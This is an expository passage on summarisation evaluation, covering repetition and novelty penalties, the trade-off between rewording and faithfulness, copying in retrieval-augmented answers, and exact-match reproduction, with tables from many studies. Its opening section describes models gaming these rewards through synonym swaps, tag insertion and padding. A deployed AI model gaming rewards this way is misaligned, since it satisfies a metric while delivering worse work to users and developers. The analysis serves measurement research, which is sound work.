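A penalty acts only on what its formula counts. The easiest way around an exact-match formula is to swap a word or two. "The Senate proposed a tax bill; the Senate suggested a tax plan" repeats its point, but no run of three words recurs. It therefore passes the 3-gram ban. Its redundancy score, its rep-3 and the penalty in Fan and colleagues' reranker are all 0.

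Synonyms can also be used to get around copying penalties. Under Dreyer and colleagues' rule with h = 4, copying the bridge article's 14-word opening sentence multiplies its probability by 0.0002. Replacing "old" with "ageing" splits the copied fragment in two and raises the multiplier to 0.015, which is 73 times as high. The program will therefore choose "ageing" even if the model gives that version a probability 50 times lower, and the result is the same sentence with a slightly worse word.

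One of Dreyer and colleagues' own examples is similar. Two summaries of an article about a panda cub have the same first sentence, except that "his debut" becomes "its debut". The second sentence changes from "The zoo has not said when it will reopen" to "It's not clear when the zoo will reopen". MINT rises from 0.46 to 0.67, though the content barely changes.

These rules operate during generation, so the model doesn't learn anything from them, but it can learn the shortcut from a training reward. When Kryściński and colleagues added the novelty reward to a model already trained on ROUGE, novel 3-grams rose from 24% to 40%, but novel words only from 2.2% to 3.2%. Most of the gain must have come from new combinations of the article's own words. In one of their sample summaries, two of the three sentences begin with "new:", a tag that probably comes from CNN's bullet points. If the tag isn't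 in the article, each use creates a novel 3-gram without any rewording.

*Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical reasoning model, also repeated phrases to earn length rewards, and its developers added a 3-gram penalty that applies only above a certain share of repeats. This penalty does not discourage padding below that level or padding in different words. *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026) argues that models trained with a repetition penalty learn to "cheat" by adapting to it and become worse at predicting text. Its own method repairs models that have already collapsed into repetition and is not part of standard training. The results of Yeo and colleagues and *DeLoop* count against the claim about cheating as a general rule, since their models improved at the task or looped much less after training with a penalty.

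Leaving out a penalty is also risky if the judge doesn't notice repetition. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a small Qwen model's repetition score rose from 11.51 to 13.58 after training with rewards based on a grading rubric. The model also began inserting stray characters into its stories. The score fell to 7.52 with a different training method that compared outputs in pairs.

Checking a penalty requires a measure that the penalty doesn't use. For a model trained to avoid repeating 3-grams, that could be the similarity between whole sentences, which would detect the reworded Senate example. For a model trained to produce novel 3-grams, the share of novel words is an easy first test, and readers' ratings are a better one.

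## How faithfulness changes as summaries copy less

The easiest way to make a summariser more faithful is to make it copy more. Sentences taken whole from the source seldom contain false claims, so any method that increases copying, deliberately or not, tends to score better for faithfulness even if the model is no better at rewording. A reader who sees only the faithfulness score can't tell whether the model rewords more accurately or just copies more.

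*BLooP*, a recent method, steers language models toward word pairs from the source by adding a fixed bonus, at each step, to the logit of every token that would complete such a pair. People compared summaries of 50 articles by Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, with and without the method. They judged the summary with *BLooP* more faithful for 9 articles (18%) and less faithful for 4 (8%), and saw no difference for the rest. Flipping a fair coin 13 times would give a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4 about a quarter of the time, although the paper calls the improvement significant.

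The summaries also copied more. On CNN/Daily Mail, they contained 2.0% of the new words in the reference summaries, down from 4.0%. The paper presents this loss as an acceptable tradeoff for faithfulness. It doesn't show whether the method does anything beyond increasing copying, which would require a comparison with another system that copies as much.

### Rewording and errors in models up to 2020

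In *FEQA*, Durmus and colleagues measured how faithfulness relates to copying in five summarisers. They left out every output sentence that was a whole source sentence or an unbroken piece of one, and asked crowd workers whether the remaining sentences were faithful. Each row of the table gives the average share of workers who answered yes, over 200 sentences. TConv is a convolutional network built for XSum.

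| System | Trained on | Novel 3-grams | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | CNN/Daily Mail | 13% | 70% |
| FastRL | CNN/Daily Mail | 50% | 68% |
| Bottom-Up | CNN/Daily Mail | 42% | 64% |
| BERTSum | CNN/Daily Mail | 39% | 95% |
| Pointer-generator | XSum | 97% | 40% |
| TConv | XSum | 99% | 39% |
| BERTSum | XSum | 98% | 61% |

Durmus and colleagues conclude that summaries become less faithful as they become more abstractive. This is clearly true between the two datasets but not within CNN/Daily Mail, where BERTSum's sentences had three times as many novel 3-grams as the pointer-generator's and far fewer errors.

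The two datasets differ in more than the amount of rewording. An XSum reference is the opening sentence of a news article, and the model's input is the rest. The opening often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article, so a model trained on these pairs learns to add details that aren't in its input. In one XSum output, the basketball player Lamar Odom had been "found dead in a helicopter crash", although the article said his condition was unknown.

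The pointer-generator's faithfulness rate of 70% is low because the test left out copied sentences, which made up about 70% of its output. If all of those were faithful, its overall rate would be about 91%. Dreyer and colleagues later had people judge randomly chosen sentences from the same system, including copied ones, and found that 92.5% were faithful. The pointer-generator is therefore among the most faithful systems of its time when all its output is counted, although about three in ten of the sentences it changed substantially were unfaithful.

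### Making one model copy more or less

Dreyer and colleagues tested how faithfulness changes when the same model rewords more. They used BART models for the CNN/Daily Mail, XSum and Multi-News datasets. For Multi-News they trained two models, one that took 800 words of the joined articles as input and one that took 500. Each model summarised 600 test examples several times, with a different strength each time for the decoding rule that penalises or rewards long copied fragments. This gave 17 settings and 10,200 summaries.

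For each summary, a program picked one sentence at random, favouring longer ones, and showed it with the nine most similar source sentences to three crowd workers. The workers had passed a test that 85% of applicants failed. Dreyer and colleagues call the resulting rate factuality but define it as consistency with the source, which is faithfulness.

Each cell of the table gives the average MINT score as a percentage, followed by the percentage of sentences that workers judged faithful.

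| Decoding rule | CNN/Daily Mail | Multi-News, 800 words | Multi-News, 500 words | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong reward for copying (h = 1) | not run | not run | not run | 55.8 / 53.7 |
| Strong reward for copying (h = 2) | 9.7 / 94.8 | 26.8 / 82.2 | 33.6 / 73.5 | 74.5 / 51.7 |
| None | 17.6 / 91.2 | 37.0 / 73.5 | 45.9 / 66.5 | 80.8 / 45.3 |
| Mild penalty (h = 4) | 43.5 / 87.0 | 56.1 / 68.5 | 62.3 / 59.7 | 84.0 / 43.7 |
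| Strong penalty (h = 2) | 70.8 / 76.7 | 76.2 / 53.5 | 79.7 / 46.5 | 88.3 / 40.7 |

Faithfulness fell at every step in every column. With 600 summaries, some steps are too small to mean much on their own, such as the drop from 45.3% to 43.7% on XSum, but such a consistent pattern across 17 settings is very unlikely to be chance.

On CNN/Daily Mail, the mild penalty more than doubled MINT and lowered faithfulness by about 4 points, and the strong penalty lowered it by another 10. The mild penalty barely changed ROUGE-L (41.0 without it, 41.5 with it), and people who compared summaries with and without it for informativeness and coherence preferred the ones with the penalty. On XSum they preferred the summaries without a penalty, and on Multi-News the results were mixed.

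A third summary of the panda cub article, with a MINT score of 79.5, shows what can go wrong when a summary copies very little. The article says that the cub made his debut on Wednesday in a five-minute live stream, but the summary says that he was born on Wednesday and that the birth lasted five minutes.

These figures may overstate how much rewording reduces faithfulness in general. The penalty pushes a model away from its most probable wording, and BART was trained on CNN/Daily Mail references, which copy a lot from their articles. A model trained on more heavily reworded summaries might lose less faithfulness.

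### Equal rewording, unequal faithfulness

Dreyer and colleagues drew a straight trend line through each model's results and used it to estimate faithfulness at a MINT score of 50, which they call F@50. F@50 is 84.4 for CNN/Daily Mail, 68.9 and 64.4 for the two Multi-News models, and 56.7 for XSum. Fitting lines to the published points gives values within about one point of these.

The XSum figure is an extrapolation, because even the strongest reward for copying lowered that model's MINT score only to 55.8. But the gap in faithfulness also appears in the measured results, without the trend lines. With the strong penalty for copying, the CNN/Daily Mail model had a MINT score of 70.8, and 76.7% of its sentences were faithful. With a reward for copying, the XSum model had a similar MINT score of 74.5, but its faithfulness was 51.7%.

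So the training data strongly affects faithfulness, apart from how much rewording it encourages. The two Multi-News models learned from the same reference summaries, but the 500-word model saw less of the articles, so more of each reference had no support in its input. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that this taught it to make things up. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) avoided XSum in *Faithful or Extractive?* because an earlier study found that almost 77% of XSum's references contain hallucinations.

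### Combining the two numbers

Dreyer and colleagues also propose a single score that takes account of both properties:

adjusted faithfulness = (2 × faithfulness + MINT) ÷ 3

They argue by analogy with search. A search engine can reach very high precision by returning only the results most likely to be relevant, so evaluators also check recall, the share of relevant documents it returns. Likewise, a summariser can reach very high faithfulness by copying, so evaluators should also check how much it rewords.

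They give faithfulness double weight because they see it as a basic requirement, since errors can harm society, and see new wording as a desirable matter of style. They acknowledge that no weight is correct in principle and follow a convention of counting the more important measure twice. They use an ordinary weighted average because the F-score, the usual way to combine precision and recall, would fall steeply towards zero for a copied summary, however accurate it was.

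These are the scores for BART on CNN/Daily Mail:

| Decoding rule | Faithful | MINT | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reward for copying | 94.8 | 9.7 | 66.5 |
| None | 91.2 | 17.6 | 66.7 |
| Mild penalty | 87.0 | 43.5 | 72.5 |
| Strong penalty | 76.7 | 70.8 | 74.7 |

The first setting is the least faithful and the last is the most faithful. Nearly one sentence in four is wrong with the strong penalty, compared with one in eleven without it. If errors fell independently, about 76% of three-sentence summaries would have no errors without the penalty, and about 45% with it. Having more new words is unlikely to make readers prefer the summaries written with the penalty.

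The ranking also depends on the weight given to faithfulness. If faithfulness counted 3.7 times as much as MINT instead of twice, the setting without a rule would beat the strong penalty. With a weight of 2, a system's score rises whenever a ten-point gain in MINT lowers faithfulness by less than five points. On CNN/Daily Mail the drop is about three points, so the score keeps rising even as errors increase. On Multi-News it is about five and a half, and the score moves up and down with no clear direction. A system that rewords everything and gets half its sentences wrong scores 66.7, the same as one that copies everything and gets nothing wrong.

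The search analogy also has a weak point. Searchers want the relevant documents that recall measures, but few people want new words for their own sake. Readers want a summary that is shorter or easier to read, and MINT also rises when a model swaps in synonyms that make it neither.

The adjustment is more convincing when two systems are about equally faithful. On CNN/Daily Mail, people judged 92.5% of the pointer-generator's sentences faithful and 91.2% of BART's, but BART's MINT score was 16.8 and the pointer-generator's only 5.5. BART's adjusted score is higher, 66.4 to 63.5, which is the right ranking, but readers could reach the same conclusion by comparing the faithfulness and MINT scores directly.

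The combined score becomes even less reliable when an automatic metric, FactCC, replaces the human judgements. FastRL then scores highest of the five systems at 64.1, compared with 56.2 for BART, although human judges found 81.5% of FastRL's sentences faithful, about 10 percentage points lower than for BART.

### A control curve

Ladhak and colleagues use an approach that needs no weights. They estimate how faithful a system would be if its developers had changed only how much it copies, then check whether a proposed method is more faithful than that.

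They sorted training examples by the coverage of the reference summary, split them into four groups, and trained a BART model on each group, plus a baseline on all the data. Three crowd workers then judged each model's summaries of 200 articles, and the faithfulness score is the percentage of workers who chose "faithful". The two datasets were Gigaword, where the task is to write a headline from the first sentence of a news article, and Wikihow, which pairs paragraphs of instructions with one-sentence summaries.

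On Gigaword, the model trained on the least extractive quarter of the data had a coverage of 50.3% and a faithfulness of 71.8%. The models trained on the other three quarters had a faithfulness of 79.5% at 60.6% coverage, 86.7% at 73.6%, and 89.2% at 86.9%. Joining these four points gives the control curve, and a method that really improves faithfulness should score above it.

Ladhak and colleagues tested two published methods. Loss Truncation drops training examples that the model predicts very poorly, which often have unsupported references. The other method uses DAE, the trained faithfulness checker, to find unsupported words in the references and ignores those words in training. The table shows the Gigaword results for both methods and for two versions of the selector, Ladhak and colleagues' own method. The control value is read from straight lines between the four points.

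| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Control at the same coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector, balanced | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |
| Selector, cautious | 79.9 | 88.0 | 87.9 | +0.1 |

On Gigaword, both published methods improve faithfulness over the baseline by three or four points, but they also copy more, and neither does better than a plain BART model trained on more extractive examples. On Wikihow, DAE lies above the curve, so Ladhak and colleagues conclude that its improvement is inconsistent. The Gigaword results are safer to rely on because the paper gives different Wikihow figures for the baseline in different tables.

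The selector works in three steps:

1. The four models trained on different quarters each write a summary.
2. A version of FactCC, trained further on the human judgements, scores each summary for faithfulness.
3. The selector discards summaries below a threshold and picks the one that copies least from the rest.

The balanced version copied much less than the baseline and was slightly more faithful. The cautious version, which uses a higher threshold, copied more and had almost no advantage over the control. With 200 articles, a difference of two or three points could be partly luck, though several other thresholds also gave results two to three points above the curve.

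Some of the rewording is slight. For a paragraph about staying hydrated with bowel disease, the baseline wrote "Drink plenty of water to stay hydrated" and the selector wrote "Drink plenty of fluids to stay hydrated". This one-word change lowers coverage but makes the summary barely more abstractive.

Ladhak and colleagues also checked how good a selector could be by using human judgements to choose the summaries. Picking the least extractive of the most faithful summaries gave a faithfulness of 98.0% at a coverage of 63.6%, where the control would be about 81%. The same judgements were used to choose and score the summaries, so votes that were favourable by chance inflate the 98%. Still, the result suggests that at least one of the four models usually wrote a faithful summary, and that the hard part is identifying it.

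A reference can have low coverage because its writer reworded the source or because it includes facts that the source lacks. The control models trained on low-coverage references therefore learn both to reword and to add unsupported facts. This probably makes them less faithful than rewording alone would, so the left end of the curve is easier to beat. The method also requires training several models on data with a wide range of copying, whereas Dreyer and colleagues' decoding rule needs only one model.

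### Copied sentences that mislead

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a summary of the bridge article could consist of these two sentences from it: "Engineers found deep cracks in two of its four supports last winter. The council expects the repairs to cost three million euros." Its coverage is 1 and its density is 11.1, but a reader can't tell what has the cracks. All the comparisons above nevertheless treat the summaries that copy most as the safest, and Katwe and colleagues even describe BART's CNN/Daily Mail summaries as having "zero hallucination risk" because they copy from the source.

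Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, looked for such problems in 1,600 summaries, which 16 extractive systems had produced from 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Two annotators read each one. They found at least one problem in 484 summaries, or 30.3%:

| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A word such as "he" or "that" refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Such a word refers to nothing in the summary, or could refer to several things | 15.4% |
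| A linking word or sentence fragment creates a false connection | 1.1% |
| A linking word or sentence fragment lacks the context it needs | 10.7% |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% |

One of the articles, about Mount Everest, says that most climbers fail to reach the summit but do leave their trash, and "that's why" an Indian army team plans to collect some of it. One system copied the sentence about failed climbers and the one beginning "That's why" but left out the trash in between, so its summary implies that the team is going because most climbers fail. Another system, which extracts parts of sentences, put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash".

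The 30.3% figure uses a broad definition of unfaithfulness. Only wrong references and false connections make a summary say something the article doesn't support, and together they affect at most 5.1% of summaries. The other problems included in the figure leave summaries confusing, incomplete or slanted. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 30% to 42% of abstractive summaries of the same kind of article were unfaithful, mostly by stricter definitions. Copying was therefore much more faithful than the abstractive summarization of that period, but it still produced some unsupported claims.

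Summaries made of the article's first three sentences had the fewest problems, because an opening passage usually makes sense by itself. Summaries from two oracles, which choose text to maximise the overlap with the reference summary, had the most. The oracles tend to take sentences from the middle of an article, where words like "he" and "but" depend on what came before. ROUGE therefore failed to detect these problems, since the oracle summaries had the highest possible scores.

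Two automatic faithfulness checkers, FactCC and DAE, did little better, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.05 with the total number of problems per summary. Both look for claims that the source doesn't support, but each copied sentence is supported when checked by itself. BERTScore had the highest correlation of the existing measures, at 0.37. ExtEval, a new measure from Zhang and colleagues, reached 0.54. It checks whether pronouns refer to the same thing in the summary as in the article, whether linking words still have the context they need, and whether the summary's tone differs from the article's.

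Some of these errors are easy to repair. ExtEval flagged 32 summaries for wrong references, 28 of them correctly. A simple program fixed 16 of those 28 by replacing the pronoun or phrase with the article's first mention of what it should refer to. The repaired summaries copy slightly less but are more faithful.

### Newer language models

Apart from Llama 3.1, the systems in the studies discussed so far date from 2022 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current systems. In *UniSumEval*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) tested whether the trade-off still held for large language models. They collected 225 texts from nine fields, including news, medical papers, meetings and science fiction, and had nine models summarise each. Human annotators checked every sentence for errors. The study measured rewording as the average share of novel 1-grams, 3-grams and 5-grams.

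| Group | Models | Sentences without errors | Correlation between faithfulness and rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, smaller models | BART, Flan-T5 | 80–84% | −0.24 |
| Open models | Phi-2, Mistral, Llama 2, Mixtral | 81–97% | −0.14 |
| Proprietary models | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 2.1 | 96–97% | 0.05 |

A negative correlation means that more reworded summaries were less faithful. The correlation was weak even for the older models, where rewording accounted for about 6% of the variation in faithfulness, and it disappeared for the proprietary models. Lee and colleagues point out that this contradicts the earlier findings.

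There are two reasons to be careful with the 0.05 correlation. First, when 97% of sentences are correct, summaries hardly differ in faithfulness, so there is little variation for rewording to correlate with. Second, the annotators may have missed errors. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had two experts recheck some of the labels, and the *UniSumEval* labels had a balanced accuracy of only 80%. Labeling mistakes pull a correlation toward zero.

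Min and colleagues raised that accuracy to 93% by showing annotators a short debate between language models, one arguing that a sentence was faithful and another that it wasn't. With this help, annotators objected to more sentences. In English, 86.1% of GPT-4o's sentences were faithful, 86.2% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's and 89.4% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These figures are lower than those for the older proprietary models in *UniSumEval*, probably because the texts were different and the checking was stricter, not because the newer models were worse.

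Other measurements give much lower error rates. *HalluLens* (2025) cites a public leaderboard on which, in December 2024, GPT-4o's summaries had a hallucination rate of 1.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 4.6%. A trained model judges the summaries, and as FactCC and DAE showed, such models can easily learn to give copied text higher scores. The hallucination rate alone isn't enough to rule this out.

*Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models still tend to copy the material they receive, and that the conflict between accuracy and natural expression is sharper in smaller models. In *SCURank* (2026), small models that had learned to summarise CNN/Daily Mail from the output of larger ones had higher coverage and density than both the larger models and human writers. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge,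 Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) found that answers to questions had fewer properly cited sentences when they reworded their sources more.

Summaries can still be unfaithful when a model reasons before it writes. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compared eight reasoning strategies and three models with built-in reasoning on eight datasets. Explicit reasoning strategies often brought summaries closer to the references but could make them less faithful, while built-in reasoning tended to make them more faithful but further from the references. Giving the reasoning models a larger reasoning budget sometimes made their summaries less consistent with the source. This trade-off is between quality and faithfulness, and neither measures how much a summary rewords its source.

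In the best models of 2023, the trade-off between copying less and staying faithful had become too weak for Lee and colleagues to detect. The much stronger models that have since replaced them probably don't need to copy to be accurate, but the trade-off still matters for small models.

The trade-off between rewording and faithfulness has never described human writers well. People reworded more than any of the models in *Not too long do read*. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues split human and model summaries into single claims and checked each claim against outside sources, using four different methods. The human summaries scored higher on average, by 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Checking against the source alone can give a different result, because writers often add true background that the article lacks. Liu and colleagues argue that when people add information from outside the article,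 they usually do so on purpose to give context, whereas models more often make it up. A check against the source counts both as errors, so it penalises human writers more heavily.

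## Answers that are meant to copy

Readers of a summary usually accept good rewording, but some tasks need the source's exact words. A lawyer who asks for a contract's termination clause wants the clause itself, and a doctor who asks about a treatment may want to see the sentence in the guideline. Systems for such work often use retrieval-augmented generation, where the source is the set of documents the system retrieved. High coverage and density are then desirable, at least up to a point.

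### Copying degree

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) take coverage and density from Grusky and colleagues and call them "copying degree". They began with RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which annotators marked the words that the retrieved text didn't support. Its question-answering part has answers from six models to 839 questions, and the models with a higher copying degree hallucinated less.

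This comparison covers only six models, and they differ in more than how much they copy. A model might copy more and hallucinate less because its developers trained it well for this kind of task. The comparison therefore can't show whether any one model would make fewer errors if it copied more.

Long and colleagues then took four open models, from Mistral-7B to the much larger DeepSeek-V3, and had each of them answer with different amounts of copying. They used three prompting methods:

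- **CP-Order:** the model picks relevant sentences from the source, word for word, and only decides their order.
- **CP-Link:** the model does the same, but also writes linking sentences of up to 15 words.
- **CP-Refine:** the model writes an answer that copies heavily, a second prompt has it review the answer, and it revises for up to five rounds.

CP-Refine stops early if the answer reaches 0.99 on this score:

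copying score = 0.6 × coverage + min(density^0.25 ÷ 4, 0.4)

The second part stops growing at a density of about 6.6, so copying whole paragraphs adds nothing more. An answer needs coverage of at least 0.98 to pass, but a density of about 6 can be enough. The copied bridge summary would score 1 and the mixed one 0.88.

The table shows results for Mistral-7B, a small model, on RAGTruth. The baselines prompt the model to rely strictly on the documents, with or without citations. MiniCheck is a model trained to judge whether the source supports each sentence. For the ratings, another language model compared answers in pairs, and a higher rating means fewer errors. Perplexity is computed with GPT-2, and a lower value indicates more fluent text.

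| Method | MiniCheck | Rating for distorted facts | Rating for false connections | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.6 | 1507 | 1495 | 19.5 |
| Baseline with citations | 57.8 | 1473 | 1476 | 14.4 |
| CP-Order | 91.3 | 1468 | 1472 | 65.6 |
| CP-Link | 89.4 | 1519 | 1520 | 73.3 |
| CP-Refine | 82.2 | 1534 | 1538 | 18.5 |

Strict copying more than tripled perplexity, probably because sentences copied from different places don't follow on from each other. CP-Refine avoided this increase. The size of the increase varied by model. CP-Order hardly changed the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B but more than doubled that of DeepSeek-V3, from 27.5 to 59.1.

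CP-Order has the best MiniCheck score but the worst ratings. MiniCheck works sentence by sentence, so it misses the kind of false connection that *Extractive is not Faithful* found between copied sentences. The pairwise comparison covers the whole answer. But CP-Order is rated only slightly below the baseline. If the ratings work as they do in chess, the 39-point gap means the baseline would win about 56% of comparisons with CP-Order.

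CP-Link did worse than the table suggests. For each of the three other models, it had the lowest rating for false connections on RAGTruth. With Llama 3.1 8B, its rating was 1328, while every other method had at least 1498. The likely cause is the linking sentences, which are short and so barely affect coverage or density.

### Training a model to copy

Long and colleagues used these answers to train CopyPasteLLM with direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to write the better of two answers. For each question, their pipeline generates six answers, three of them by the copying methods, and removes weak ones. A language model then picks the best of the rest. If the dataset gives the correct answer, the pipeline adds it to the end of the winning answer and adds wrong answers to the other copied ones. The pipeline used only 365 questions, each giving about five pairs of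 answers.

On FaithEval, the Llama-3-8B version scored 92.8%. The strongest baseline, Context-DPO, scored 80.2% after training on 18,000 examples. The untrained model scored 66.5%, and GPT-4o scored 47.5%.

The margin is less impressive for two reasons. First, 241 of the 365 training questions came from FaithEval itself. Long and colleagues removed them from the test, but CopyPasteLLM had still trained on the same kind of question. On ConFiQA, a similar benchmark absent from its training data, CopyPasteLLM beat the best baseline that also hadn't trained on ConFiQA by 5 to 9 points. Second, much of the gain came from the added answers. Without them, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. Training without the copied answers also lowered accuracy, so copying did contribute.

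The next table compares methods built on Llama-3-8B. Length, coverage and density are medians for step-by-step answers. The hit rate is the share of these answers that contain the expected answer. Accuracy is measured separately, by prompting for only the letter of an option.

| Method | Length in tokens | Coverage | Density | Hit rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 199 | 0.55 | 2.7 | 34.2% | 67.1% |
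| Context-DPO | 160 | 0.63 | 4.2 | 36.7% | 80.2% |
| CopyPasteLLM | 126 | 0.84 | 10.5 | 37.2% | 92.8% |
| CoCoLex | 75 | 0.99 | 50.1 | 17.9% | 69.2% |

The first three rows fit the idea that more copying is better, but CoCoLex, a decoding method that favours copying, does not. It copies almost everything and has the lowest hit rate, which Long and colleagues attribute to reproducing the context without selecting from it.

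### When the document is wrong

Each FaithEval question comes with a passage that researchers altered to support a false answer, and a model scores by choosing that answer. A score of 92.8% therefore means that the model nearly always followed the altered passage. This is useful if the documents are reliable and the model's own knowledge is out of date, but if a retrieved document is wrong, the model will tend to repeat the error. Long and colleagues' analysis of the model's internals suggests that training mainly lowered its confidence in knowledge that might have exposed a bad document.

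With unaltered passages, CopyPasteLLM still did better than the untrained models, averaging 95.7% against their 90.3%. The gain depended on clear evidence. On medical questions where experts had agreed at once, accuracy for Llama-3-8B rose from 75.5% to 86.9%. Where the experts had first disagreed, it rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B fell slightly. A model gains nothing on these tests by noticing that a passage is false.

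In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (2026), holding a model strictly to the retrieved documents gave worse results than using no documents in 30% of cases. However, models in the study also ignored good evidence several times as often as retrieval failed to supply it, so pushing them towards the documents would often help.

### What quotations do for the reader

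Copying also makes an answer easier to check. Worledge and colleagues compared answers to 480 questions at five points between quoting and free rewording. The first is plain search results, and the second is an answer made of marked quotations. The third rewords the quotations without changing their content, and the fourth may also leave things out and draw conclusions. The fifth may add claims that have no citation.

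| Kind of answer | Average words | Sentences that the citations didn't fully support |
|---|---|---|
| Search snippets | 236 | not given |
| Quotations | 57 | 10% |
| Reworded, same content | 60 | 11% |
| Condensed, with conclusions | 33 | 15% |
| Free, with added claims | 38 | 24% |

Quoted words made up 82% of the quoted answers, and the quotations averaged 14.5 words, which implies a density of roughly 12 or more. People found these answers less fluent and less useful than the reworded ones. For a question about whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer gave four facts about the films and directors but left out the answer, "no". An explanation of the Episcopal Church for a third-grader kept the words "bicameral" and "synodical". The condensed answers solved both problems.

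Readers took over 40% longer to check a sentence when quotations were reworded with no change of content, and up to three times as long when GPT-4 wrote the answer first and another program matched it to sources afterwards. A reader who trusts a quotation only has to check that it isn't taken out of context, while a reader of a paraphrase also has to check the rewording.

Errors were also easier to spot in the quoted answers, where a sentence that lacked full support usually had no citation. In the reworded and condensed answers, most such sentences had a citation that supported only part of what they said, so the reader had to compare the sentence with the citation to find the gap.

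A quotation can still mislead when taken out of context. Only 3 of the 1,383 citations in the quoted answers failed to support anything in their sentence, all for this reason. One answer about Indian law quoted "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right" from a web page where it was an exam statement for students to judge true or false.

Worledge and colleagues recommend quotations for work such as finding legal documents or reading patient histories. They suggest rewording that stays within the source for turning a doctor's conversation with a patient into medical notes, and free rewriting for brainstorming. The answers date from 2024, and newer models probably make fewer errors when they reword. But a better model doesn't remove most of the extra checking time, because that time comes from the reader's work.

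### Exact quotations that prove too little

Worledge and colleagues told their annotators that they could trust every quotation to be word for word, because a program had matched each one to its source. Without such a program, the reader depends on the model to quote correctly.

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models, 222 clinical questions and four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The prompt required an exact quotation for every claim. A program looked for each quotation in the cited section, allowing for formatting differences and an ellipsis in the middle. A language model then judged whether the quotations supported the whole claim. For the last column, the researchers searched the same sections for better quotations where the model's own were inadequate.

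| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most models quoted accurately, but their quotations often covered only part of the claim. If an answer says the bridge will close for six months and repairs will cost three million euros, the quotation "close the old bridge for six months" supports only the first half. The last column shows that the guidelines supported most of these claims, so the usual fault was an incomplete quotation rather than an invented fact. Claude Haiku 4.5 quoted less accurately, with only 69.0% of its quotations passing the check.

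The instruction seems to matter a lot. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), models drafted education plans that quoted parents' concerns. The prompt asked for the parents' own words but didn't demand exact quotation. Only 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations appeared word for word in the transcript, compared with 95.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The test used only ten interviews.

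An exact copy can also be irrelevant. One method in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) replaced unsupported claims with sentences from the source. In one case, it replaced a claim about ambiance with a sentence about the menu; the replacement was fully supported but did not address ambiance.

### Exact match

A single wrong character makes a password useless, and a missing "not" reverses a contract clause. Density is a poor guide to such errors. Suppose a user asks for the sentence in the bridge article about the cost of repairs:

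| Output | Coverage | Density | Found word for word in the source | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right sentence | 1.00 | 10.0 | yes | yes |
| The same, with "four million" for "three million" | 1.00 | 5.4 | no | no |
| The same, without "euros" | 1.00 | 9.0 | yes | no |
| The right sentence and the one before it | 1.00 | 27.0 | yes | no |
| The article's opening sentence | 1.00 | 14.0 | yes | no |

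Coverage is 1 even for the wrong amount, because "four" occurs elsewhere in the article. Density is higher for two of the wrong outputs than for the right one. Searching the source for the output catches the wrong amount but not a passage that is too short, too long or the wrong one. Only exact match, which compares the output with the passage the user asked for, catches all four errors, but someone must mark the right passage in advance.

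In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used exact match to test how well models reproduce random strings that look like security keys and passages from contracts, scientific articles and Python code. They ignored only harmless differences in spacing and blank lines. Some errors were wrong tokens in the middle of a passage, such as a lowercase "p" where the key had a capital. In others, the model stopped too early or ran past the end.

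They also built CopyGen, a form of copy-constrained decoding. Like DRY, it looks for matches with the latest tokens of the output, but it searches the source and encourages the model to continue the match. It works in three steps:

1. If the last five or more tokens also occur in the source, a small trained network decides whether to copy.
2. A second network proposes how many tokens to copy.
3. For each proposed token, the program takes the token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. A third network adds a correction, and the program stops copying at the first token whose total isn't above 0.

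If the source token has a logit of 7.9 and its strongest rival has 8.1, the model alone would write the rival. Adding a correction of 0.5 to the difference of −0.2 gives 0.3, so the program copies the source token.

The table gives the share of exact matches:

| Model | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.0% | 77.2% | 97.4% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 77.2% | 80.3% | 67.2% |
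| Qwen3-8B with CopyGen | 34.8% | 86.2% | 96.5% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 96.5% | 94.5% | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, with CopyGen | 96.5% | 94.5% | 98.3% | 96.8% |

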